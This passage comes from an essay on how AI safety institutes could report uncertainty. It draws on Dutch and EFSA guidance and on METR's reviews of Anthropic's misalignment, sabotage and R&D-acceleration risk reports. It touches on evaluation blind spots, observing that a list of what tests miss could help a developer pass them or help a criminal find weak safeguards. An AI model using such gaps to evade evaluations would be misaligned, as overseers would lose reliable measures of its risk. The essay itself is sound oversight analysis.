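*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows what an outside check can add. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. The METR reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

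In NUSAP's terms, the two sides agreed on the Numeral and disagreed on the Pedigree. This disagreement matters for policy because a minister who read only the word "low" would not know whether to expect the risk to stay low. It may stay low for the next model if the safeguards are the reason, but if the reason is that the models are limited, there is less cause for reassurance as they improve, and by METR's measure they improve quickly.

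An outside reader can also catch simpler mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating research. It found that a staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence from after the model's release supported that conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report.

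These checks depend on the developer's cooperation. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. According to a Japanese report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team in mid-October, with no veto over their risk analysis.

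Better access did not let readers see more of the evidence. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors. The press reported the main result, that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, but outsiders could not check most of the evidence behind it. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

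METR sensibly printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A column of pedigree scores would be a useful addition. An institute that could not describe a company's internal survey might still be free to reveal that the survey scored 1 for empirical basis and 0 for validation. Readers would have to trust the scores, but they would learn more than from a redacted paragraph.

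### Who gives the order

The Dutch agency adopted its guidance after a public scandal and a unanimous motion in parliament. An AI safety institute might need a similar shock, such as a model doing serious damage after the institute had told ministers it was fairly harmless. The misalignment incidents of 2026 put pressure on the developers of the models involved, but they did not show that an institute's figures were wrong.

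An AI safety institute should not count on a critic like the Dutch statistician de Kwaadsteniet to expose its mistakes. He could point to figures published in the Environmental Balance, but a critic inside an AI institute would often have to reveal confidential test results to make the same case.

In the Netherlands, top management ordered the guidance and made it compulsory. An AI safety institute's director could do the same for staff, but not for the companies whose models the institute tests. The Dutch agency ran most of its own models and could publish an uncertainty margin without asking a company for permission. An AI institute would need to negotiate the right to do this in its access agreements before the first test, while it still has some bargaining power. METR's terms for the November assessment are a useful minimum. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything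 and whether METR's findings depended on what was missing.

An institute that depends on a developer for access could also hesitate to give the developer's evidence a 0 if it worries that it won't be invited to test the next model. A Dutch ministry once left uncertain indicators out of a study, and a developer could likewise offer only the tests that give clean results. The checklist's questions about problem framing would help staff notice such omissions, but someone senior would have to be willing to publish what they found.

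### Compulsory in every assessment: the food safety guidance

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, introduced its own rules in 2018. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) calls its application "unconditional". Every assessment must state which sources of uncertainty the assessors identified and how these affect the conclusion.

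EFSA's rule is better than the Dutch one because it specifies what the finished assessment must contain, rather than requiring the use of a checklist, so any reader can see whether the assessors complied. The existence of a rule doesn't prove that people follow it, and use of the Dutch checklist was patchy even though it was compulsory. An AI safety institute with tighter deadlines should expect at least as much neglect unless readers can check compliance in what it publishes.

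An agency can also have reasons other than a scandal to adopt uncertainty guidance. In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues (2018) write that one of EFSA's reasons was that its founding regulation requires transparent risk assessments. Every panel and unit tried the draft guidance on at least one assessment during a trial year. Some participants doubted whether they could quantify uncertainty by expert judgement, or worried about the time it would take. Others suggested that certain kinds of assessment did not need uncertainty analysis. EFSA's scientific committee allowed no exemptions, but let assessors choose simpler methods when time was short.

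The most useful idea for an AI institute is EFSA's treatment of standardised assessments, which follow a fixed procedure. Assessors look for anything unusual instead of analysing the procedure's usual uncertainties again each time. If they find nothing, a very brief statement is enough. EFSA also has a streamlined route for urgent requests.

An institute that reports every few weeks could analyse its standard set of tests thoroughly once and publish the result. Later reports would mention only what was different, such as a developer allowing four days of access when the tests need ten. Suppose the full analysis takes 25 working days, about the expert time needed for a workshop like the one on the Dutch energy model, and the check for each report takes half a day. With 20 reports a year, the total would be 35 days, compared with 500 if every report had a full analysis.

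The weak point is that AI tests become too easy as models improve. By March 2026 the best models had nearly reached the limit of what METR's earlier tasks could measure, and METR introduced harder ones in November. The institute would have to repeat the full analysis whenever it replaced its tests, perhaps once or twice a year.

The institute's teams would also need quick access to help, because a team with three weeks to finish cannot wait long for a central unit. Benford and colleagues recommend that at least one expert in each panel and working group be trained in the guidance, and that all assessors learn the basics of judging probabilities. The Dutch agency had a support unit, and some analysts valued being able to take questions to a chief scientist. A small institute could start with one trained person on each testing team and a statistician shared by all the teams. These people would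 need permission to see the confidential results.

EFSA and the Dutch agency disagree about how far to quantify uncertainty. Benford and colleagues include NUSAP and uncertainty matrices in their list of methods, but rate qualitative methods as easier to use and less rigorous. They prefer probability because decision-makers need to know how likely the possible answers are, and they think experts can give a probability for any well-defined question. The Dutch guidance gives assessors more room to leave deep ignorance unquantified.

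For AI, EFSA's demand for a well-defined question is probably more valuable than its demand for a probability. Testers can answer "Can this model break into our test network within a day, with no human help?", but nobody could ever determine the true answer to "Is this model safe?" EFSA also requires assessors to report, next to the probability, any uncertainty they could not quantify, and to make clear that the probability depends on it. An institute might write that the chance of a successful break-in is 5%, assuming that the model performed as well as it could in the tests. This is much better than "the risk is low", though a reader would still want to know what the 5% is based on.

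### Claims that expire

An AI assessment can be out of date on the day it appears, whereas a Dutch forecast for 2030 can still be useful a year after publication. On 5 November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July had been low, and added that those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold by then. The review appeared almost four months after that July date, slightly longer than the time horizon takes to double.

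A document can also change while it is under review. Anthropic revised a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 while METR (2026) was reviewing it, so METR reviewed both the 11 February and 3 March versions.

The Dutch checklist helps only a little with findings that go out of date, because it offers just the Unit field in NUSAP, which has room for a date. An AI safety institute should also state what would make a finding lapse, such as the release of a stronger model or a change in the safeguards. It should publish short notes quickly and keep long reviews for claims that apply to more than one model.

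### What readers would do with it

Three-quarters of the readers in the Dutch survey wanted to know more about what uncertainties meant for policy, and far fewer wanted to know more about where the uncertainties came from. Officials who read AI assessments probably want the same. An AI safety institute would find policy implications harder to explain without an agreed risk model, but it could still draw some practical conclusions from the trend.

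Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law on AI. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 100 times as long by then. If the doubling time is 10% longer or shorter, they will be roughly 65 or 170 times as long. Those two results differ by a factor of about 2.6, slightly more than the factor of 2.3 by which errors in the human times could change today's figure. An official planning two years ahead should therefore care more about whether the doubling will continue than about whether the horizon is really 27 hours. An institute could say this in its summary and put the scoring method in an annex.

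Some readers would use the uncertainty for their own purposes, as Dutch officials admitted doing. A developer that opposes new rules could quote the 12 hours, and a campaigner who wants a pause could quote the 62. Both could also quote the pedigree, the developer to argue that the evidence of danger is too weak to justify restrictions, and the campaigner to argue that the evidence of safety is too weak to justify releasing the model.

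The Dutch nitrogen dispute showed that published uncertainty margins have little effect when the permit rules ignore them. The same could happen with thresholds for AI. Better wording will not prevent this, but a rule about the burden of proof could limit it. For example, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold. That finding would require action if the developer had to show that its model had not crossed the threshold, but not if someone else first had to prove that it had. The government should choose between these rules before the first disputed result, while nobody knows which side the choice will favour.

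An AI institute also has readers whom the Dutch agency never had to consider. A precise list of what its tests miss would help a developer that wants to pass them, or a criminal looking for weak safeguards. Future models may also learn from the list if it ends up in their training data. The Dutch idea of layered reports would work if the inner layers were confidential. In the public version, the institute could state that its tests for hacking skills cover only some kinds of attack, and that a model's true ability may be higher. In the government's version, it would name the kinds. Reviewers with security clearance would have to check the confidential part.

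### Better statistics first?

Many evaluators would rather spend the time a checklist takes on better statistics and replication, and they have a good case. The human times behind the 27-hour figure are mostly estimates. Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, about two working years, but it would make the figure more reliable, while a pedigree score only records that it is weak. A good statistician would have caught the faults in Anthropic's survey. Replication also takes less work than it used to. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which found the problems with the human times without a checklist. There is also no controlled evidence that the Dutch checklist ever improved a report.

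Statistics can improve only some of the rows in the matrix. Fithian and ErnestScribbler both learned a lot from METR's data, but those data can't show whether the tasks resemble the work that governments worry about. More accurate human completion times would narrow the range of 12 to 62 hours, but they wouldn't answer that question. Outsiders also can't replicate a test if the developer has withdrawn the model or redacted the evidence. In such cases, a frank description of how well founded the result is may be all that readers can get.

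If an institute can't afford both, it should hire a statistician and pay for human timings rather than adopt the checklist. But it would rarely have to choose, because the shortest form of the checklist might take a team half a day. It could reserve pedigree workshops for figures that are both influential and doubtful, like the Dutch figure for paint.

Frequent reports would also let an institute test whether the checklist works. It could use the checklist on a random half of its reports, then ask outside readers who do not know which reports used it to list the weaknesses they find in each report and check whether the report mentioned them. At 20 reports a year, the institute would have 40 to compare after two years, while the Dutch agency, with one Environmental Balance a year, would have needed 40 years.
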